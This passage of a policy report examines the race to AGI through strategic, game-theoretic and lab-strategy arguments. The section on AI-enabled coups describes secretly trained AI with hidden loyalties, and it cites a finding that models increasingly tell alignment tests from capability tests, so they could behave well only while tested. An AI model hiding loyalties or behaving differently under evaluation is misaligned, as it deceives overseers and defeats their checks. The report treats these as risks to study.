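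AI might be different from earlier technologies because it could improve many of them at once, including weapons, espionage and persuasion. To dominate another nuclear power, though, the leader would have to stop it from retaliating. That might mean finding all of its submarines or breaking into its command systems undetected, and it would have to work the first time. It is unclear whether two and a half years' extra progress in software would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely, and much of the case for racing depends on the answer. If the winner only gets richer and better armed than its rivals, being first is valuable but doesn't justify a large risk of extinction.

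A lab would probably not get to keep such an advantage, because no government is likely to let a private company hold the power to defeat its army. The strategic value of winning would go to the state that took control of the lab, or to whoever the AI actually obeyed.

### When the winner is a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, considers who that might be. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to carry out orders, and such refusals have stopped or weakened many would-be dictators. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

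The paper describes three ways it could happen. The head of a state or company could replace human staff with AI openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly train an AI to serve them, and that hidden loyalty could persist in the successors it helped build and that governments then used. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it before others could respond.

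All three get easier as the lead grows, because nobody else has an AI good enough to detect the plot or resist it. A race may also make them more likely by giving labs a reason to keep secrets, so that fewer employees know what the best models can do.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most powerful systems. Checking for loyalties may be hard, because an AI that knows when someone is testing its loyalty can behave well until the test ends. METR's *Notes* describe a finding that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their ability. Sharing access is more promising, but a country in a race would have to give up some of the secrecy that protects its lead.

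A coup requires both a large lead and someone willing to abuse it, so these coup scenarios aren't predictions. But they show that "our side wins" is an incomplete description of an outcome, because citizens of the winning country could lose their say in how it is run. Most of them would then have gained little from coming first.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to. They start with two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and care most about their own survival. From these, they conclude that a race would increase three dangers.

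The first risk is great-power war. If China believed that the United States was about to gain the power to defeat it permanently, it would have strong reasons to sabotage American data centers, or even attack them, while it still could. The United States would have the same reasons if China were ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

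Next, the builders might lose control. An AI able to defeat a nuclear superpower could presumably also defeat its builders, and a race would leave them little time to make sure it wouldn't. Finally, whoever had the power to overcome a foreign state could also use it at home, which threatens liberal democracy in much the way Davidson and colleagues describe.

Someone who expects superintelligence to be less powerful can avoid this problem, but then winning is worth less too. The benefit of winning and the danger rise together, so a supporter of racing who assumes a decisive advantage when counting the benefits has to assume it when counting the risks as well.

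The argument is weaker if a rival doesn't expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away won't start a war over it, and one that underestimates the leader may not act in time. The leader might therefore win quickly and without a fight. But this requires keeping a project this important secret from foreign spies while thousands of people work on it, and Katzke and Futerman's other two dangers would remain. A small lead that nobody expects to become decisive is also less provocative, so the trap applies better to an all-out national project than to the commercial race of 2026.

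Katzke and Futerman conclude that states have good reason to cooperate if each can trust the others to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The case for a democratic lead

The best-known defender of racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he agrees that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and very dangerous. He concludes that democracies must build it first, because otherwise a dictatorship would gain the power to make its rule permanent. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a few decades' technological advantage destroyed a large Iraqi army within weeks, and argues that AI could create a similar advantage in a few years or less.

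Whether this justifies extra risk depends on how much racing improves a democracy's chances. The example below uses invented numbers, with a democratic victory worth 100, a rival dictatorship's victory 20 and a catastrophe 0. A careful effort has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and democracies have a 50% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. An all-out race doubles the risk to 20% but raises that chance of winning to 80%. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

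| Assumption | Careful effort | All-out race |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 54 | 67.2 |
| Racing raises the chance of winning only to 60% | 54 | 54.4 |
| The dictatorship's victory is worth 70 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| A small group seizes power after 10% of democratic victories with care, 40% with racing | 50.4 | 46.7 |

The last row values a seizure of power at 20, the same as a foreign dictatorship. Aschenbrenner's conclusion follows from the original numbers, and a reader who shares his view of permanent dictatorship may well accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid it. But the advantage of racing nearly disappears if the rival responds by racing harder, so that the extra danger raises the chance of being first by only ten percentage points. People who count future generations may also put a higher value on any outcome in which humanity survives, because even a long dictatorship might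 end.

Aschenbrenner also gives a reason to want a lead that doesn't depend on defeating anyone. A country that is two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety at the most dangerous stage, and one that is two months ahead can't. This is a good reason, provided that gaining the lead doesn't reduce safety by more than the extra time later improves it. If research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, a six-month pause lowers a 10% risk to 8.9%. Racing to gain time for that pause would therefore be self-defeating if it raised the risk from 10% to more than about 11.2%. If AI helped researchers remove 80% a year, the same pause could offset an increase from 10% to as much as 22%. In either case, the leader has to stop and use the time for safety while a rival six months behind catches up.

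## Working out why rivals race even at a loss

A lab deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory is the study of such decisions. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. When a whole concert audience stands up, nobody sees better than if everyone had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone loses their view.

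Researchers have built several models of how the race to AGI could end up in an equilibrium like this. In all of them, competition can push labs into taking risks that no lab wants, but the models differ on whether labs would stop if the danger were great enough.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

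A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, since it only matters who built the AI if the AI works. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

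s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives an s of 1 or more. The table shows this chance when μ is 2, along with the results of the formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
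| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity predictably make the race more dangerous. Knowing the teams' capabilities can also make it more dangerous, though this is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 produces an AI that is 80% safe, and a lead of 0.1 produces one that is 10% safe.

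*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a follow-up paper, describes how revealing teams' capabilities reduces competition when the teams are far apart but increases it when they are close together. The frontier labs of 2026 were close together, so published rankings may well have made them less careful.

Adding teams can also occasionally reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

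These teams choose how careful to be, but they can't agree to hold back together. The model leaves out how much the prize is worth compared with the danger.

### When mutual restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models both the prize and the danger. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a careful pace and hurrying at the expense of safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first. The winner receives A and the loser receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one hurries, the slower side's chance falls to x. If either country hurries, both lose an amount, c, which covers dangers such as accidents, new weapons and loss of control.

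Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Two careful countries can each expect 60, the average of winning and losing. A country that hurries while its rival is careful can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − c, or 76 − c. Hurrying is therefore worth an extra 16 before subtracting the cost, and mutual restraint is stable only if c is more than 16. In general, it requires:

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The next table gives one country's payoff on each side of that threshold.

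| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Hurries | Careful | 66 | 51 |
| Careful | Hurries | 34 | 19 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Hurrying is better whatever the rival does, so both hurry and end up with 50 each, although they could have had 60. The name comes from a story about two suspects the police question separately. Each can shorten his own sentence by betraying the other, so both do, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent.

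When c is 25, the two countries face a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint is now stable, because a country that broke it would drop from 60 to 51. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival is racing loses the 25 whether or not it races too, and slowing down alone would only reduce its payoff from 35 to 19. Mutual racing therefore remains stable however large c becomes.

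A country needs less trust in its rival to hold back when the danger is greater. If q is the probability that the rival will be careful, then with these numbers a country should be careful when q × c is more than 16. It has to be more than 64% sure of its rival when c is 25, but only more than 16% sure when c is 100. Two countries that both see a huge danger could hold back with very little trust, but they would still need some.

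A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar case by comparing the race with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom, neither side wants to break a mutual pause once the chance of doom exceeds W ÷ (W + D). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that is 10%. As a commenter points out, the threshold depends heavily on what the decision-makers want. With the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's simplest model, it would be 97%, so a leader who hoped to live that long might break a pause that most voters would want to keep.

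Countries can also respond to each other over time. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy in which each country stays careful until the other hurries, and then hurries forever. Cheating helps only if AGI arrives before the rival notices and responds. Suppose c is 10, a response takes a year, and hurrying doesn't change what either country earns before AGI arrives. The cheat then gains 16 times the chance that AGI arrives within the year, and loses 10. Restraint is stable if that chance is below 62.5%, even though the same countries would race if they could choose only once. Faster detection would make restraint more stable, because the cheat would have less time to win. The threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country may expect to win before its rival can respond.

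### Why shared ruin cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a bleaker conclusion. Two rivals can each deploy AGI at any time. Deploying it costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the follower gets a share S of the prize, V, and the leader gets the rest. If it fails, both suffer ruin, D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
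- Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The cost of ruin, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines. A player deciding whether to lead or follow looks only at the difference between them, so the ruin cancels out. Leading is better as soon as the prize is more than:

I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

But deploying is worth the risk to the leader only if its own payoff is above zero, which requires a prize of more than:

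(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × π)

With a 90% chance of success, a cost of 1, ruin of 100 and nothing for second place, rivals deploy once the prize passes 1.1, though the risk is worth taking only above 12.2. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If the prize is 5, for example, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. Because the leader loses less, both sides try to deploy first, although each would rather that nobody did.

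If ruin meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the leader would expect to lose 96.5 and the follower 100. The difference is still 3.5 and the rivals still race, but the gamble isn't worth taking unless the prize is above 112. In this model, a larger loss from ruin makes racing a worse mistake but doesn't make the rivals less likely to race.

Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect the peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has not to start one. In Tan's race, holding back just lets someone else take the same gamble. Tan also predicts that a small AI disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would raise both sides' estimates of D, which cancels out. It would help only if it led governments to change what the winner receives or what a reckless developer has to pay. In his model, labs that consider themselves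 safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry.

### Making the first lab pay or share

One of Tan's remedies is to make the developer liable for a loss that its rival doesn't share. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so he proposes that labs put up money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

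In Tan's formula, the liability has to be 2D to make a lab wait as long as it should. The lab already counts its own ruin, but society has to count the rival's too. With the numbers above, a liability of 200 would raise the deployment threshold from 1.1 to 23.3, the point at which the two players gain from AGI on balance. Tan admits nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but he thinks smaller sums would still help. A liability of 20 would raise the threshold to 3.3.

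The remedy could be cheaper than his formula suggests. In the formula, the lab loses the money only if its AI fails, which happens one time in ten, but under his proposal it would lose the money as soon as it deployed without a certificate. If that loss were certain, 20 would be enough to raise the threshold to 23.3, a tenth of what the formula requires. Even that would be far too much if D stands for the end of humanity, and the remedy would depend entirely on the people who issue the certificates.

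His other remedy is to share the prize. A windfall clause is a binding promise, made before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of any enormous profits from AGI. The table shows how the two thresholds change as the follower's share grows.

| Follower's share of the prize | Rivals deploy once the prize passes | Worth the risk to the leader above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 16.3 |
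| 40% | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 50% | Never for the sake of being first | 24.4 |

The suicide region disappears only when the shares are almost equal. In Tan's formula, the necessary share is (1 − π) × D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π) × D), which gets closer to one half as the danger grows. That share also has to go to the rival. If the winner gave 47.6% of the prize to the general public and the rival got nothing, the threshold would rise only to 2.1, because coming second would be as bad as before.

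Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing because the winner will dominate its rival completely. A promise to share the prize matters most in that situation, but it is also least reliable, because a winner that powerful could break it. Profits are also easier to divide than military power. Prize-sharing therefore looks more useful among companies, whose agreements courts can enforce, than among states.

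Kapelko (2026) raises a broader version of this problem in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. Liability, windfall clauses and inspections all need an enforcer, and there is no world government. He instead proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange deals between labs to share computing power or data, then spend its fees on alignment research. He recognizes that the deals would speed up AI. The scheme would reduce the danger only if the research it funded improved safety without doing much for capabilities, and the two are often hard to separate.

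### What happens with more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

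A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, but the firms race anyway.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why firms might race even at an expected loss. Four firms are racing for a prize of 100, with a 30% chance of doom, in which each would lose 300. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. Each firm has a one in four chance of winning, so it expects 0.25 × 70 − 90, or −72.5. A firm that quit would still face the same chance of doom but have no chance of the prize, so it would expect −90. Quitting would be better only if it cut the chance of doom to below about 24%. If all four quit, each would get zero, which is better than any of these payoffs.

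Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that since doom would affect such firms whether or not they race, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be why some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that bound everyone would let a firm be more careful without falling behind.

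Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each spends some of them on safety, but they increase it when the market is above the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small industry, and Dziuda suggests that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to take fewer risks.

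Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding labs. His model covers the period from when AI can automate AI engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research.

| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
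| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for three labs | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing labs are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of the competition to match them. The model adds the comparison with the other rows. If the assumed risk for three racing labs is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%.

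He also separates two reasons labs go too fast. First, a lab that speeds up endangers every lab's future but counts only the danger to its own. Second, it takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. Under the common rule, labs would accept another month's delay to reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts the delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points, and 7.5 of those points come from the contest for the prize.

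This contest also limits what safety rules can achieve. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would respond by racing faster. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, the contest would disappear, since no lab could get ahead. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But real labs would be tempted to withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

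### Whether a greater danger would stop the race

Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough danger makes restraint possible, while Tan finds that the size of the danger makes no difference. They differ because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, both sides can hold back, and then neither is harmed by the other's haste. In Tan's model, a player that waits becomes the follower, so its rival is certain to deploy. Tan explains the difference in the same way, saying that the RAND model describes the decision before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

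His model can cover both cases with one more number. Let q be the probability that the rival will deploy AGI anyway, with the same chance of failure, if this player waits. If there is no prize for second place and nobody loses anything when both wait, the player should deploy once the prize is more than:

(I + (1 − q) × (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 1.1 if the rival is certain to deploy (q = 1), 2.2 if the probability is 90%, 6.7 if it is 50%, and 12.2 if the rival is certain to wait. The ruin cancels out completely only in the first case. If there is a 10% chance that waiting would prevent the disaster, raising the disaster's size, D, from 100 to 10,000 raises the threshold from 2.2 to 112. So Tan's claim that the size of the danger never deters anyone is too strong for a player with any real doubt that its rival will deploy.

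Each side's q depends on what it thinks the other believes. If both are sure that the other will deploy, both will deploy and prove each other's belief correct. This is the same trap as mutual racing in the RAND model, where slowing down alone saves nothing. The two models agree about that situation, and Tan starts from it.

Real labs can change their speed at any time and watch how others respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that do this. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research. In the simplest version, this risk is constant per unit of time.

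Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and reduces its rival's by about 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm's AI. If the danger is below 5% a year, permanent restraint isn't an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, the firms could end up either racing or keeping pace with safety research. Above 10%, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, but racing at all times isn't.

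In this model, a greater danger can end the race because a leader that slows down alone gains a period of safety. The risk comes from the most advanced AI, so when the leader slows to a safe pace, the danger disappears until the follower catches up, even if the follower never slows down. If the danger is high enough, that period of safety is worth losing some of the lead. In the RAND model and in Tan's, the leader gets nothing in return for slowing down alone.

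Pacing can break down if firms are slow to see what their rivals are doing, because a firm that cheats can build a lead with models it hasn't released. In the example, if firms discount future profits at 15% a year and the danger is 7% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive as long as new models stay hidden for no more than about 4.7 years. If the danger is 5.2% a year, the limit is about five months. If the danger is so high that racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, pacing can survive however long models stay hidden.

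More transparency isn't always better, though. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers firms that can't resume racing once they stop and aren't sure their rival is rational. With little trust that it is, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, and with a lot of trust, an endless race becomes unlikely. Clark (2026), summarizing the paper in *Import AI 468*, highlights its finding that "each firm would like to stop second". Better monitoring makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will soon see and follow. But it also reduces the downside of waiting for the rival to stop first, so a moderate improvement in monitoring can make an early stop less likely, and a larger one can make it likely again.

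### Where real labs break the assumptions

Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything. The evidence so far is that leads are short and several labs can earn a lot of money at once. A follower that expects 40% of the prize has a deployment threshold five times as high as one that expects nothing. But a lab that expects recursive self-improvement to make a small lead permanent will act as if the winner takes everything, even if that turns out to be wrong.

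The RAND model assumes that one country's haste creates the full danger, so a second country's haste adds none. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because several labs cutting corners have more chances to cause an accident than one does, as the incident at Hugging Face suggests. If the second country to hurry added more than 16 to the cost in the earlier example, it would do better to stay careful, and mutual racing would no longer be stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

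The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a trade-off between speed and safety. The two often conflict, but an AI that does what its users intend is also a better product, and an accident can set a lab back months and drive away many of its customers. Labs therefore have some selfish reasons for caution that these models leave out. The players in the models also care only about their own payoffs, whereas the people who run real labs sometimes care about strangers too. Those people may also want to be the one who builds AGI, which would make them race harder than they would for profit alone.

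Many of the lab leaders who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 kept racing afterwards. They would do that in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a coordination game if they didn't trust one another. If a lab knew that the others had stopped, it would stop too in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing in order to win. Leaders can say they would stop whether or not they mean it, so their statements are weak evidence either way.

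Informed people disagree widely about the danger, and assuming that they agree does more than any other assumption to make cooperation look easy. In the RAND example, suppose one country puts the harm from haste at 5 and the other puts it at 50. The first will hurry whatever the other does. The second would much prefer that both hold back, but it knows that the first will hurry, so it expects a payoff of 10 if it hurries too and −6 if it doesn't. It therefore hurries as well, so the less worried country's estimate determines how fast both go.

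## Testing the argument that a careful lab should stay in the race

If the least worried competitor sets the pace, a careful lab may achieve little by leaving the race. Others would build AGI anyway, and the lab would lose its chance to build it more safely, show its rivals how, and influence the laws that apply to all of them. By this reasoning, people who believe AGI could kill everyone might still have a duty to help build it.

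### The founding reasons

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

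Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei describes the founding idea as reducing the risk from everyone's models, not just Anthropic's. In his September essay, he calls this a "middle way" between leaving the technology alone and building it recklessly.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023. According to Tan, Musk presented xAI's "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a correction to OpenAI and Google, whose models he considered misaligned. Tan also cites Altman, who applies the same reasoning to countries when he argues that AGI led by the democratic United States is the only hedge against authoritarian AGI.

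Distrust of the existing labs thus helped produce new ones. Although they can't all be right, the founders can each sincerely believe that their own lab is the safest, partly because they worry about different things. Someone who mainly fears a dishonest AI will rank the labs differently from someone who mainly fears a bioweapon.

### Four conditions

The argument for staying in the race holds only if others would build AGI without the lab, the lab is safer than they are, its presence doesn't speed them up much, and it keeps its standards and influence under commercial pressure.

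The example at the start of the report put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if a careful lab races and 12% if it steps aside. Those figures could come from a race in which five labs are equally likely to reach AGI first. The careful lab's AGI would carry a 6% risk. An AGI from any of its four rivals would carry a 12% risk, or 11% if the rivals copy some of the careful lab's practices. With the careful lab in the race, the overall risk is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 11%, or 10%.

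The table changes one condition at a time. The fourth row assumes that safety research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumption | Risk if the lab races | Risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 12% |
| If it stays out, there is a 20% chance that nobody builds AGI | 10% | 9.6% |
| It is no safer than its rivals, and they copy nothing | 12% | 12% |
| Its presence brings AGI forward by a year | 12.5% | 12% |
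| Commercial pressure halves its safety advantage and its influence | 11% | 12% |

With the original numbers, the lab does more good than harm unless it brings AGI forward by more than about ten months. But if commercial pressure halves the lab's advantages and its presence also brings AGI forward by six months, the risk is 12.3%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out.

### When every lab thinks it is safer

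A lab that trusts itself more than its rivals has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

D × (π_self − π_rival)

As in Tan's basic model, D is the loss from ruin. The other two terms are the lab's own estimates of the chance that its AI, or its rival's, would be safe. If second place is worth nothing, the lab deploys AGI once the prize is more than:

(I − D × (π_self − π_rival)) ÷ π_self

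Suppose the harm from a disaster (D) is 100, the cost of deployment (I) is 1, and the lab's chance of success is 90%. If the lab thinks its rival is equally safe, it deploys once the prize passes 1.1. If it thinks its rival is just one percentage point less safe, it deploys for any prize above zero. A larger disaster would make that difference in safety matter more, so the people most afraid of AGI can have the strongest reason to build it quickly.

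Tan's formula, like his basic model, assumes that the rival will deploy if this lab doesn't. Suppose a lab is unsure of this, cares only about avoiding disaster, and puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it deploys and 20% if its rival does. Deploying then makes sense only if the lab thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to deploy otherwise.

Two labs that each think they are safer than the other can make things worse for both. Suppose they are equally careful, and the risk of launching is 20% today and halves every year. Each lab judges its own risk correctly but thinks its rival's is twice as high, and neither cares about the prize.

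1. Lab B plans to launch in a year, when the true risk will be 10%. Lab A thinks B's risk will be 20%, so it decides to launch in six months, when its own will be 14%.
2. Lab B finds out and thinks A's launch would carry a 28% risk. It decides to launch today, at 20%.

Each lab was trying to prevent a disaster, but together they doubled the chance of one. If Lab A were right about its rival, the risk would still double, because Lab B's launch today would carry a 40% risk, compared with 20% if it had waited a year as planned.

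The same belief makes it hard for OpenAI to act on its charter's promise to step aside. OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was safe enough to be trusted with AGI, and a lab that joined the race because it distrusted the others is unlikely to do so. An outside judge whom both labs trusted could help, but the charter doesn't provide for one.

### The race to the top

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible and competition then pushes others to adopt them. He rejects the idea that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The spread of these practices could reduce the risk even if another company builds AGI first. In the example above, it lowers the rivals' risk from 12% to 11%.

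Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check his account. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Hiring also seems more likely to spread easy practices than demanding ones. A rival might publish a safety report to attract a few good researchers, but it would need a much stronger reason to delay its best model by six months.

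Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more power to make the others improve, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent when the company is behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic took a stronger position after the White House published an accord on superintelligence, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place".

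Whether the tension is worth accepting depends on whether the best lab's safety practices are good enough. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Lifland says the long slowdown he considers necessary would probably require an international agreement. If they are right, a careful lab could be safer than its rivals and still be far too dangerous. But if good engineering and moderate caution can solve most of the problem, as Amodei believes, better practices at every lab would help a great deal.

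### What rivals copied

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its own assessment of the policy. Some companies have also adopted filters like Anthropic's to block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon.

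The frameworks then influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Such laws could matter more than voluntary imitation because they also bind companies that don't care about their reputation for safety.

But Anthropic may not have caused all of this. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* argues that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why the labs' frameworks look alike. The state laws can't have caused the first frameworks, which came earlier, but the labs may have written them because they expected regulation. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), though otherwise critical, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. That seems fair, although nobody has measured how much safer those practices made the competitors'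 models.

Anthropic acknowledges that other parts of its plan failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't call them safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

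### Promises the labs changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive similarly said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

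This applies the argument for staying in the race to a promise to stop. The argument could be correct and still make the lab less trustworthy, because a lab could use it to justify dropping nearly any promise that reduces its lead. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had made the company fall behind.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change abandons many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Both descriptions are accurate, and Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to mistake the policy for a binding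 promise.

The new policy replaces the promise with three that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them.
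- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

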